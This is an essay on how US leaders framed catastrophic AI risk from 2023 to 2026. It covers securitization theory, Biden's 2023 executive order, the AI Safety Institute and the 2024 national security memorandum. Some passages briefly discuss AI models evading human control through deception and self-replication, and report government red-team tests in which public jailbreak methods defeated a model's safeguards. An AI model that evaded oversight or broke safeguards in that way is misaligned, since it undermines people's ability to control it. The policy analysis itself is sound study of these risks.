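# How United States Leaders Have Framed Catastrophic AI Risk, 2023 to 2026

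## How one AI danger can be described as a threat to humanity or to the nation

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths. Existential risk is the narrower chance of human extinction, or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Discussions of both usually focus on misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people use AI to do something terrible, such as build a biological weapon. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct.

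American leaders have changed how they describe these dangers more than once since 2023. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated AI largely as a set of risks for government to manage. President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put competition with China first, and in 2026 his administration returned to government testing of AI models for security reasons.

Each of these is a framing, a choice about how to describe who is in danger, from what, and what should happen next. The choice matters because two officials who agree on every technical fact about an AI model can still want opposite laws if one sees a hazard that all countries share and the other sees a weapon that an enemy might get first.

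### How an issue becomes a matter of security

International relations scholars have a theory of how such choices work. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), a founding book of the Copenhagen School. They kept the old idea that security concerns survival, but they were interested in how people come to see an issue as an urgent matter of life and death, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains. They called this process securitization.

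In rough outline, securitization begins when someone with standing, such as a president, announces that something people value faces a threat to its existence. The valued thing is called the referent object, and traditionally it is the state. An audience, which might be Congress, the voters or a few generals depending on the measure, then accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the speaker gains license for steps that ordinary politics would hold up, such as secrecy, emergency powers or a crash program. The announcement is itself a kind of action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats the 1998 book's comparison with betting, promising and naming a ship, all of which people do by saying the words.

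In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply securitization theory to twenty-five American texts on AI. They point out that a successful securitization shows that the speaker persuaded people, but not that the danger was real. Presumably, a real danger can also stay outside security politics for decades because nobody with standing names it or because the audience isn't persuaded.

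The referent object can be larger than a country. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) call securitizations on this larger scale macrosecuritizations, and the largest candidate for protection is humanity as a whole. They observe that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while anyone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Humanity, unlike a nation, has no neighbors or rivals to define itself against. Still, in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a nearly pure attempt at macrosecuritization. It published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

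### Sears on why such bids fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023 soon after finishing a doctorate, tried to explain why states so rarely accept these bids. The dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, contains an argument that breaks into five steps:

1. No world political body has both the authority to declare a threat to humanity and the means to act on it.
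2. The outcome therefore rests with the great powers acting together. (Sears elsewhere defined a great power as a state that could itself destroy humanity, and counted three: the United States, Russia and China.)
3. Inside each great power two stories compete. In one, the technology endangers everyone. In the other, a rival endangers the nation.
4. Three conditions decide which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the domestic advocates of each story have over the state, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.
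5. When those conditions favor the national story, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology, and the great powers put national power ahead of human survival.

Two of the three conditions in the fourth step concern domestic politics. On this theory, the views of a country's elites matter. Elites here are the presidents, advisers, legislators, senior officials and party leaders who make or directly shape policy.

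Sears studied three cases: biological weapons, AI since 2014, and the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which is the easiest to follow. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed a world authority with a near-monopoly over atomic energy, and punishments for cheating that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, demanded that the weapons be banned before enforcement was set up, and refused to give up the veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States was demobilizing its conventional forces, feared Soviet troops in Europe, and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. The Soviet Union continued its own crash program, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

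That looks like an example of step five, but the case is weaker evidence than it seems. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) judge the failure "overdetermined" because mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and their expectations of a deal were far apart. With so many causes, it is hard to say how much the choice of story contributed. They also found that support for international control could be "tenuous and cynical", so some of the people telling the humanity story may not have meant it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of newer research that builds on Sears, traces the problem to an even earlier point. Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for such measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control at all. By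 the time people widely recognized the threat, the social arrangements that had formed around the weapons made them hard to remove.

### Objections to the theory, and to security talk in general

Even if Sears is right about 1946, a national framing need not always leave humanity worse off. I think most readers will find Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells more persuasive on this point because their examples are so ordinary. A government that fears a biological attack on its own citizens may require AI developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and may tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Foreigners benefit too, even though no one intended it. A government that wants to stop China from copying its best models may force companies to guard the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained system, which also keeps them from terrorists. The United States gave up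 its biological weapons program partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and countries later negotiated the treaty banning them.

They conclude that what officials want to protect matters less than what they name as the threat and which measures they choose against it. When officials who want to protect the nation name engineered pandemics or runaway AI as the threat, their remedies tend to benefit everyone, but naming a rival produces an arms race.

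Other critics distrust security language regardless of whom it is meant to protect. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, notes the common criticism that it brings expanded executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, apply this criticism to security language about humanity as a whole. They expect a "global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states to decide what "humanity" needs. They also worry about extending security from threats, which are direct and looming, to risks, which are distant conditions under which harm might arise. Emergency measures against every such condition would have no natural stopping point. Sears had already conceded some of these criticisms. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, quotes Sears calling his own earlier work "guilty of papering-over difference"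 between communities.

The alternative is ordinary risk management. Drug makers and aircraft builders report test results to regulators without anyone declaring an emergency, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would like AI governance to become more like this over the long run. They acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent, and that the approach needs trust between governments that are now competing. They also think that a system under which the state registers, monitors and controls every AI model above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

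### One pathogen, four framings

If the named threat matters as much as the thing protected, "national security" is too broad a label for American debate. It covers both officials who fear what a model could do to Americans and officials who fear that China will build a better one. Separating these two groups, and adding the people who reject the whole subject as a distraction, brings the number of framings to four. A hypothetical American model that could guide a moderately trained biologist through the design of a pandemic pathogen could be described as a threat to humanity or to the nation.

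When the danger is framed as a threat to humanity, it does not matter which country built the model. A Chinese model with the same ability would be just as dangerous, and the disease would cross borders either way. This framing naturally leads to shared remedies, such as common rules on which capabilities developers may release, an exchange of safety findings with Beijing, and perhaps an agreed halt to training until safeguards exist. American companies would have to obey the rules even if doing so reduced their lead.

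In a national-security framing, the danger is that a terrorist or hostile state will use the model against the United States. This framing supports government tests before release, safeguards in the model, DNA screening and better protection of the weights, nearly all of which would also help other countries. But it can also justify secret military work on the same dangerous capability, and it gives officials no particular reason to help a rival make its own models safe.

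When leaders frame AI as a race, the danger is that a Chinese laboratory may soon have a stronger model, so the remedies are faster development, tighter controls on the export of advanced chips, and fewer burdens on American firms. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Under this framing, a three-month safety test looks like three months lost to a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", since each policy choice becomes a question of national survival. Companies also appeal to national security. Amazon told the White House in 2025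 that open markets and technological dynamism served it best. The race framing carries a familiar risk, which Critical Legal Thinking describes as the security dilemma. One state arms itself for defense, others cannot tell defense from attack and take precautions of their own, and everybody ends up less safe.

The fourth framing concerns present harms. Its advocates regard the pathogen as speculative and want lawmakers to deal with biased hiring software, fraud and other harms that people suffer now. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote a 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that called for rules that address "real risks" and "not fictional ones". This framing leads to consumer protection, civil rights enforcement and liability for damage, which would do little about the pathogen until someone had used it.

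The framings differ more when the danger is a system that escapes human control than when it is a pathogen. The national-security framing can cover loss of control even though there is no human enemy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, lists it beside bioterrorism and cyberattacks as a matter of national security, and proposes export controls, information security and deterrence between states. The race framing fits less well, because a country does not benefit from being the first to build a system that nobody controls. Its defenders usually answer that a long lead would give the leading country time for safety work. That answer holds only if the country would actually use the time that way, and a government that has told its public that survival depends on staying ahead will find it hard to slow down. Loss of control is therefore a better test of concern for humanity than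 bioterrorism, because concern for the nation alone would justify many of the same policies against bioterrorism.

### A yardstick of depth

Securitization theory explains well how AI reached the security agenda but is much weaker on what institutions then do about it, a limit that *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) also points out. The biological weapons treaty shows why institutions' responses need to be measured separately. Belfield doubts that the treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons program in history.

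Leaders can commit to a framing at three levels. At the first, they use only words, such as a speech, a signature on a statement or a worried question at a hearing. At the second, they back the words with offices, money or rules, such as a testing institute with a staff and a budget, or a legal duty to report. At the third, they accept something they would rather have avoided, such as binding limits on American developers or a smaller lead over China. The Baruch Plan reached the second level. It had a negotiator, a detailed scheme and a United Nations commission, but it offered an enormous sacrifice only on conditions that the other side was never likely to meet.

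When officials accept a loss to carry out a policy, the loss is evidence only of the concern that the policy serves. Controls on chip exports take sales away from American companies, so they are good evidence that officials are serious about China. They are very little evidence of concern for humanity, because they protect the American lead. Restrictions on domestic developers are better evidence of that concern, although a government that fears only terrorists might impose them too. The clearest sign of concern for humanity would be a decision to give up some advantage over China to lower the risk to everyone.

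This evidence cannot show what officials privately believe. An official who dreads extinction may talk about China because the committee wants to hear about it, and another may talk about extinction to get attention. Official texts are even weaker evidence, since committees write them and a sentence about humanity may survive only because one office insisted and nobody else objected. An agency's job also affects its vocabulary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the passages they coded in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, against 1.60 percent in Biden's order, but a national security commission would be expected to write about the military. Even a president's willingness to make a sacrifice by restraining a company can mislead, if the reason is a personal or political quarrel. And security agencies keep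 much of their work secret, so a lack of visible action on a danger is weak evidence that they are ignoring it.

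## The 2023 executive order and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI that considered whether machines might escape human control. Officials expected artificial general intelligence to be at least decades away. They concluded that worries about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, "should have little impact on current policy", because the government would want nearly the same near-term policies whether or not the worries proved right. It should work on the security, privacy and safety problems already in view, and fund some longer-term research. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the passage and calls the result "very promising". MIRI is a nonprofit that works specifically on this danger, so its praise for a few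 skeptical paragraphs suggests it had expected little. Obama told *Wired* the same autumn that a later generation, perhaps our grandchildren, would see general AI coming and figure it out.

Donald Trump's first executive order on AI, in February 2019, focused on American leadership and did not address catastrophic risk. Trump told agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets, open federal data and computing to researchers, train workers, remove barriers to the technology's use, and protect the American advantage against competitors and adversaries. The order discussed safety mainly as a condition of public trust.

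### How the extinction statement reached the White House

At the end of March 2023, Elon Musk and other technologists had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful AI systems for six months. In the White House briefing room, a Fox News reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a MIRI researcher's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She laughed (Asher, 2023, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*). According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, she promised a "comprehensive process" and pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 document about civil rights and privacy. The following Tuesday someone asked Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he answered "It remains to be seen" and "Could be" (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns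 tech execs that sell A.I. products that they must address*).

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety released its sentence about extinction, which carried weight because of who signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, and the heads of companies building the technology, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The next day, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Kirby replied that it took both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously and wanted a strong partnership with industry, but he did not mention extinction. Biden came closer to the warning a day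 later, when, as Fox News quotes him, he told Air Force Academy graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning".

At a meeting in San Francisco that June, Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled sessions with his science advisers and with company heads. All of them took place before the statement came out, so the statement should not be treated as the source of the order that followed. Aides described more everyday concerns to Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog. He had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording, and he worried about older people losing money to a caller who sounded like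 a relative. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said the film gave Biden "plenty more to worry about". Meanwhile, labor and civil rights groups were pressing the White House about harms AI was already causing. Obama, who had been content in 2016 to leave general AI to a later generation, helped draft the new policy, according to Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.

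### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, but its binding requirements for AI companies take up about one page.

Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so the White House had to rely on an existing one. It chose the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents steer private industry for the national defense and demand information about what industry can produce. The act is a reasonable basis for requiring information about a technology on which the country's defense may depend, but a much weaker one for banning a product. The order made companies report, but it did not let any official stop a training run or a release.

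Until the Commerce Department set other limits, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners also had to report large computing clusters if the machines shared one site and a very fast network and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at roughly a fifth of the general threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models rather than those already on sale.

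A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both from intruders. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This left a gap, because a company that had never tested for self-replication, for example, had no result to report.

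Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reported that by late January 2024 the White House was using the Defense Production Act to require companies to report safety-test results, and said it had met every 90-day deadline in the order. Biden also used separate emergency powers to direct Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks.

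### Who the definition was meant to protect

The reporting duty applied to a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across many settings. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". A model met the definition even if the company added safeguards for its users.

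The drafters gave three examples of such tasks, two of which involve misuse. One was making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attacker would choose the victims, but a contagious pathogen could infect anyone on Earth. The other was automating powerful cyberattacks, which mostly threaten countries and companies with valuable networks.

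The last example was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model that did this would endanger everyone, even if no hostile person were directing it. The wording is a little ambiguous, since "permitting" might also cover a person who uses a model to hide from oversight, but alongside the request for self-replication tests, it reads most naturally as a reference to loss of control. Concerns about loss of control now helped determine which companies had to report to the government, seven years after Obama's officials had said that such concerns should barely affect policy.

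The drafters nonetheless classed models that evade control, a danger to everyone, among harms to the nation, and the order did little else about them. Biological and other mass-casualty weapons had their own subsection, which called for a Homeland Security assessment, a National Academies study and a screening framework for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy only from sellers that followed the framework. The order had no comparable program for models that evade control.

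Most of the order dealt with matters other than catastrophic risk. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security as possible results of irresponsible use. One of its eight guiding principles concerns safety and security. The others cover innovation, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the order. Twenty-three of them, or 15 percent, dealt with safety standards and testing, infrastructure and cybersecurity, or weapons of mass destruction, and 21 dealt with recruiting AI specialists into government. Biden also told the Labor Department to study help for displaced workers, the Justice Department to gather the heads of federal civil rights offices, and the patent office to explain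 how its examiners should treat inventions made with AI.

Safety was more important in the order than its share of the requirements suggests, because the tasks differed widely in size and urgency. In the safety section, 90 percent of the requirements had fixed deadlines, compared with 64 percent in the section on civil rights and half in those on workers and privacy. The Stanford researchers had found in earlier work that agencies carry out tasks with deadlines considerably more often than tasks without them. The safety section also contained the order's compulsory duties on AI developers, while many of the provisions on workers and civil rights asked agencies for reports, guidance and meetings.

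### Harris on the word "existential"

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. She was in Britain for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where much of the discussion would be about the most extreme dangers. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) began by saying that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons were often called existential threats because they could endanger the existence of humanity. She then described a senior who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact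 from fiction. She proposed that AI safety should cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

Harris reframed the threat deliberately. A White House official's background note, preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), lists defining AI safety first among the speech's three goals. Harris kept the language of survival but changed what securitization theory calls the referent object, the thing under threat, from humanity to individual people and families.

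Calling these harms "existential" has some merit. A sick man who loses his insurance may die. Governments could act on such harms at once, often under existing laws, and people who would never accept a warning about extinction might accept oversight of AI on these grounds. But the argument uses "existential" in two senses. The imprisoned father can appeal, and the country that jailed him can compensate him and change its rules. After extinction nobody is left to correct anything, which is why it needs a separate word. A definition that covers the full spectrum of harms also doesn't help an official who has money to address only some of them.

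Harris acknowledged the larger danger, which some advocates of the present-harms framing dismissed. She told the audience that the threats to humanity were "without question" profound and that they demanded global action. But both of her examples were of misuse, and she did not mention systems that escape human control, although the order she was promoting did.

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed that same day, was blunter. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and they listed problems of control alongside misuse. They also covered bias, privacy and fairness, as part of the same spectrum of risks that Harris had described. Their language on extreme dangers was closer to the extinction statement than anything in Biden's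 order. Governments promised to cooperate on research and to meet again, but each kept the right to make its own rules. Speaking to reporters at Bletchley the next day, Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, called the summit "very productive" and praised Sunak for bringing governments and technology companies together. China's signature shows that Washington was willing in 2023 to join its main rival in describing AI as a shared danger.

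### The AI Safety Institute

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in the London speech, saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported that the administration had put the institute inside the Commerce Department. It was part of NIST, a Commerce agency that writes measurement standards and does not regulate companies. Engineers already trusted NIST, which helped AISI because it needed the cooperation of private laboratories. But being part of NIST also meant that AISI could not order anyone to do anything.

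AISI also had little funding. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, while Britain had started its equivalent with £100 million. In the speech that introduced AISI, Harris announced that ten philanthropies had committed an initial $200 million to AI work in the public interest, such as protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination.

AISI had a small staff. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House, became its director in February 2024, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety that April. Christiano had helped develop the now standard method of training models on human feedback, and was known for taking the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. His appointment suggests that the government was concerned about that possibility as well as about terrorists and hackers.

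In August 2024 AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Companies reported on their own tests under the executive order, but these agreements let government staff run tests themselves. The companies took part voluntarily, and AISI could not delay a release, whatever it found. AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. Publicly known methods defeated the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published these results in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and published a similar study of OpenAI's o1 in December.

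### Critics and their answers

Some critics thought that the big laboratories were frightening Washington for profit. In the days around the order, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team, argued that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to burden open-source competitors. Hinton answered that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which hardly fits the critics' theory. The reporting rule, at least in its first form, doesn't fit it either, because it applied to the few companies rich enough to train the largest models and exempted nearly everyone else.

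The more serious worry was where the rule might lead. Reason, a libertarian magazine, collected complaints from technology investors, among them Paul Graham, who feared that the government was moving toward regulating private individuals' computing. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold covers more people over time. The order did tell the Commerce Department to keep its thresholds up to date, but that addresses Graham's concern only if one trusts officials to raise them.

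Other critics focused on who was funding the people working on AI policy. *Politico* reported that autumn that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic AI risk and funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It later reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization with large grants from the same foundation, had helped shape the order's reporting requirements. Horizon and RAND replied that their funders did not direct their work. The funding was large enough to matter and probably helps explain the form of the reporting rule, but it cannot explain the whole order. Security officials had worried about biological weapons long before anyone funded an AI fellowship, and the order also included sections for unions and civil rights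 groups, whose priorities were very different.

Those groups had still feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from people AI was already hurting. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union told Boak and O'Brien that her group had met White House officials to press for tools that "work for all of us and not just a few". The order's long sections on jobs, privacy and discrimination are a fair answer to the charge of neglect, as is Harris's speech, but the answer is less convincing on policing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's AI principles before leaving government, said that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, had been one of the hardest problems inside the federal government. On criminal justice, the order called for a report from the attorney general within a year.

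### How deep the commitment went

On a scale of words, institutions and sacrifices, the Biden administration reached the second level, institutions, most clearly for misuse. It required companies to report, set up an institute to test their models, and used federal research money to push DNA sellers toward screening. It barely reached that level for loss of control, which was covered by one clause of a definition, an item in the safety reports and part of the work of the $10 million institute. The administration spoke of protecting humanity as a whole mainly in speeches and at Bletchley.

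These measures placed little burden on American AI companies. Reporting test results meant some paperwork and perhaps some loss of secrecy, but no American laboratory had to slow down, hold back a model or give up any of its lead. The same administration was willing to impose serious losses on an American company to hold back a rival in AI. Two weeks before Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, at considerable cost to Nvidia.

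The White House had reasons for asking so little. It had no statute behind it, the most dangerous models did not yet exist, and a government that can't measure a risk has some reason to start by measuring it. Harris called the companies' earlier voluntary commitments "an initial step" and asked Congress for laws. Congress did not put the reporting duty into law, and Commerce proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never completed it. The next president could therefore revoke the order on his own. Trump did so in January 2025, and in a further order (Federal Register, 2025) he told officials to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked one.

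## The 2024 national security memorandum

The 2023 executive order also required Biden's national security staff to write a separate policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. Biden signed that policy, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The memorandum and the speech that launched it show that Biden's officials had already moved far toward rivalry over AI before Trump returned to office the following January.

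Biden's memorandum sets three aims for the government: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to put powerful AI to use in national security agencies, with safeguards; and to keep working with allies and partners toward international rules. The first aim combines being ahead with being safe, which can conflict. The memorandum links the two by arguing that losing the American lead would "erode safety, human rights, and democratic norms worldwide", so that the lead protects other countries too, but it does not specify how large a lead this requires.

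Most of the memorandum concerns frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Unlike the order's reporting rule, this definition has no computing threshold and no list of dangerous abilities, which suits officials who want to buy the best models as well as test them. However, a model drops out of the category once better ones overtake it, even though it can still help a terrorist as much as before. The memorandum partly closes this gap by keeping the order's definition, which includes a clause on evading human control, for the guidance that AISI was to write for developers.

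### Who was to test what

Biden made AISI the companies' main government contact for safety testing. An official on the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) described this as a "formal charter" for the institute. Within 180 days, AISI was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the building of other models with such abilities. The last two checks come closer to addressing loss of control than the order's request for any self-replication results. The wording still allows for misuse by people, because a criminal could launch such a model.

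The memorandum assigned nuclear risks to the Department of Energy, which guards the country's weapons secrets and could test models against them. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration had 120 days to develop the capacity to test quickly and repeatedly whether a model could add to nuclear or radiological dangers. Within 180 days, it had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model, both as the developer supplied it and, where appropriate, after changes that might bring out more of its abilities. The department also had to start a pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests, while the National Security Agency was to run classified tests of cyberattack skills. AISI and the Department of Energy would each report to the president at least once a year.

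Biden left office 88 days after signing, so all of these testing deadlines fell to his successor. None of the work required companies to do anything. When a reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, an official said that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about commitments the government could make itself.

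The memorandum gave AI companies protection. Its drafters judged that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own ends. They gave the National Security Council's staff and the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to recommend how spy agencies could better detect threats to the AI industry, and told intelligence officials to list the weak points in its supply chain. They also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or model weights. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, explains these measures by arguing that it would make little sense to spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models that China could then steal cheaply.

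### Limits on the agencies' own AI

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), lists nine purposes for which agencies may not use AI. They may not use it to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They may not use it to estimate casualties before a strike unless they have tested it rigorously and trained people remain responsible for the estimate. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

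An existing Pentagon directive continued to govern autonomous weapons. A second, looser list covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue once they had assessed and tested them. One entry was malicious software designed to let AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risked unintended behavior or spreading on its own. Biden's officials, who a year earlier had wanted to know whether companies' models could copy themselves, were now setting the conditions under which an American agency might release similar software. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those conditions for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if they unacceptably impeded critical operations. The waivers did not apply to the nine bans.

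Officials told reporters that the rules' clear limits would speed up adoption, because agencies experiment less when nobody knows what the law and policy allow.

### Sullivan at the National Defense University

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, launched the memorandum before rising military and intelligence leaders. His main fear was that the United States would build the best AI and still lose because "we didn't put it on the field". He also warned that the American lead "is not guaranteed" and that rivals were trying to leapfrog American military and intelligence capabilities (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

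The memorandum never names China, referring instead to "strategic competitors" and "foreign states". Sullivan named China repeatedly, saying that it was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year, that it used AI to repress its own people, and that its digital infrastructure could leave other countries open to coercion. The memorandum may have omitted the name only because it is a presidential directive, which has foreign readers and stays in use for a long time. Officials on the press call, who spoke anonymously, also named China as the rival they had in mind.

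Neither text mentions loss of control by name. The memorandum comes closest, with its tests for autonomy, a remark that harm could occur "even without malicious intent", and a definition of AI safety that includes "unintended behavior". Sullivan said that some experts expected AI to keep improving exponentially, with each advance building on the last, and that this could happen well within the decade. He concluded that the government had to prepare for any pace of change and adopt the technology faster, but he did not discuss whether people would stay in charge of such systems.

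He argued that safety would help America move faster. Safety standards had let early trains run at higher speeds, he said, and officials who trusted an AI system would use it sooner. This is a good argument for reliability, but it doesn't help with dangers that require slowing down, and loss of control might be one.

The 2023 order began with everyday harms and relied on reports from companies. The 2024 memorandum still addressed risks to citizens' rights, but it put more weight on the risk of the country "losing ground to strategic competitors". It called for visas for foreign engineers, faster permits for data centers and power lines, and quicker government purchases of AI. The 2023 order had asked for a policy on military and intelligence uses, which partly explains this emphasis but not why the administration's most detailed instructions on testing AI for catastrophic abilities ended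 up in the memorandum.

### An extinction warning and a call to race

Biden's officials had heard a much stronger case for acting on behalf of humanity. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had paid Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, $250,000 for a study. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the firm's founders had been briefing officials on AI since 2021. Officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team was responsible for dealing with them.

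The study, published in March 2024, warned that AI could in the worst case pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". It covered both weaponization and loss of control. In *Defense in Depth*, their summary of the study, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a new agency with the power to license AI development, criminal and civil liability for developers, and an international body to verify that countries followed agreed safeguards. TIME reported that they also wanted Congress to outlaw training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. They made this case almost entirely in national security terms.

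A State Department official told Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, that the study did not represent official views, and a White House spokeswoman responded by praising the 2023 order. Gregory Allen of CSIS told TIME that Washington was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without some outside shock. The memorandum includes no such ban and no licensing agency. The contract shows little more than that one bureau thought the question worth a modest sum. Some of the study's numbers were also weak. Gladstone had asked experts at leading laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. It cautioned that these estimates were informal and probably biased, and no such incident occurred that year.

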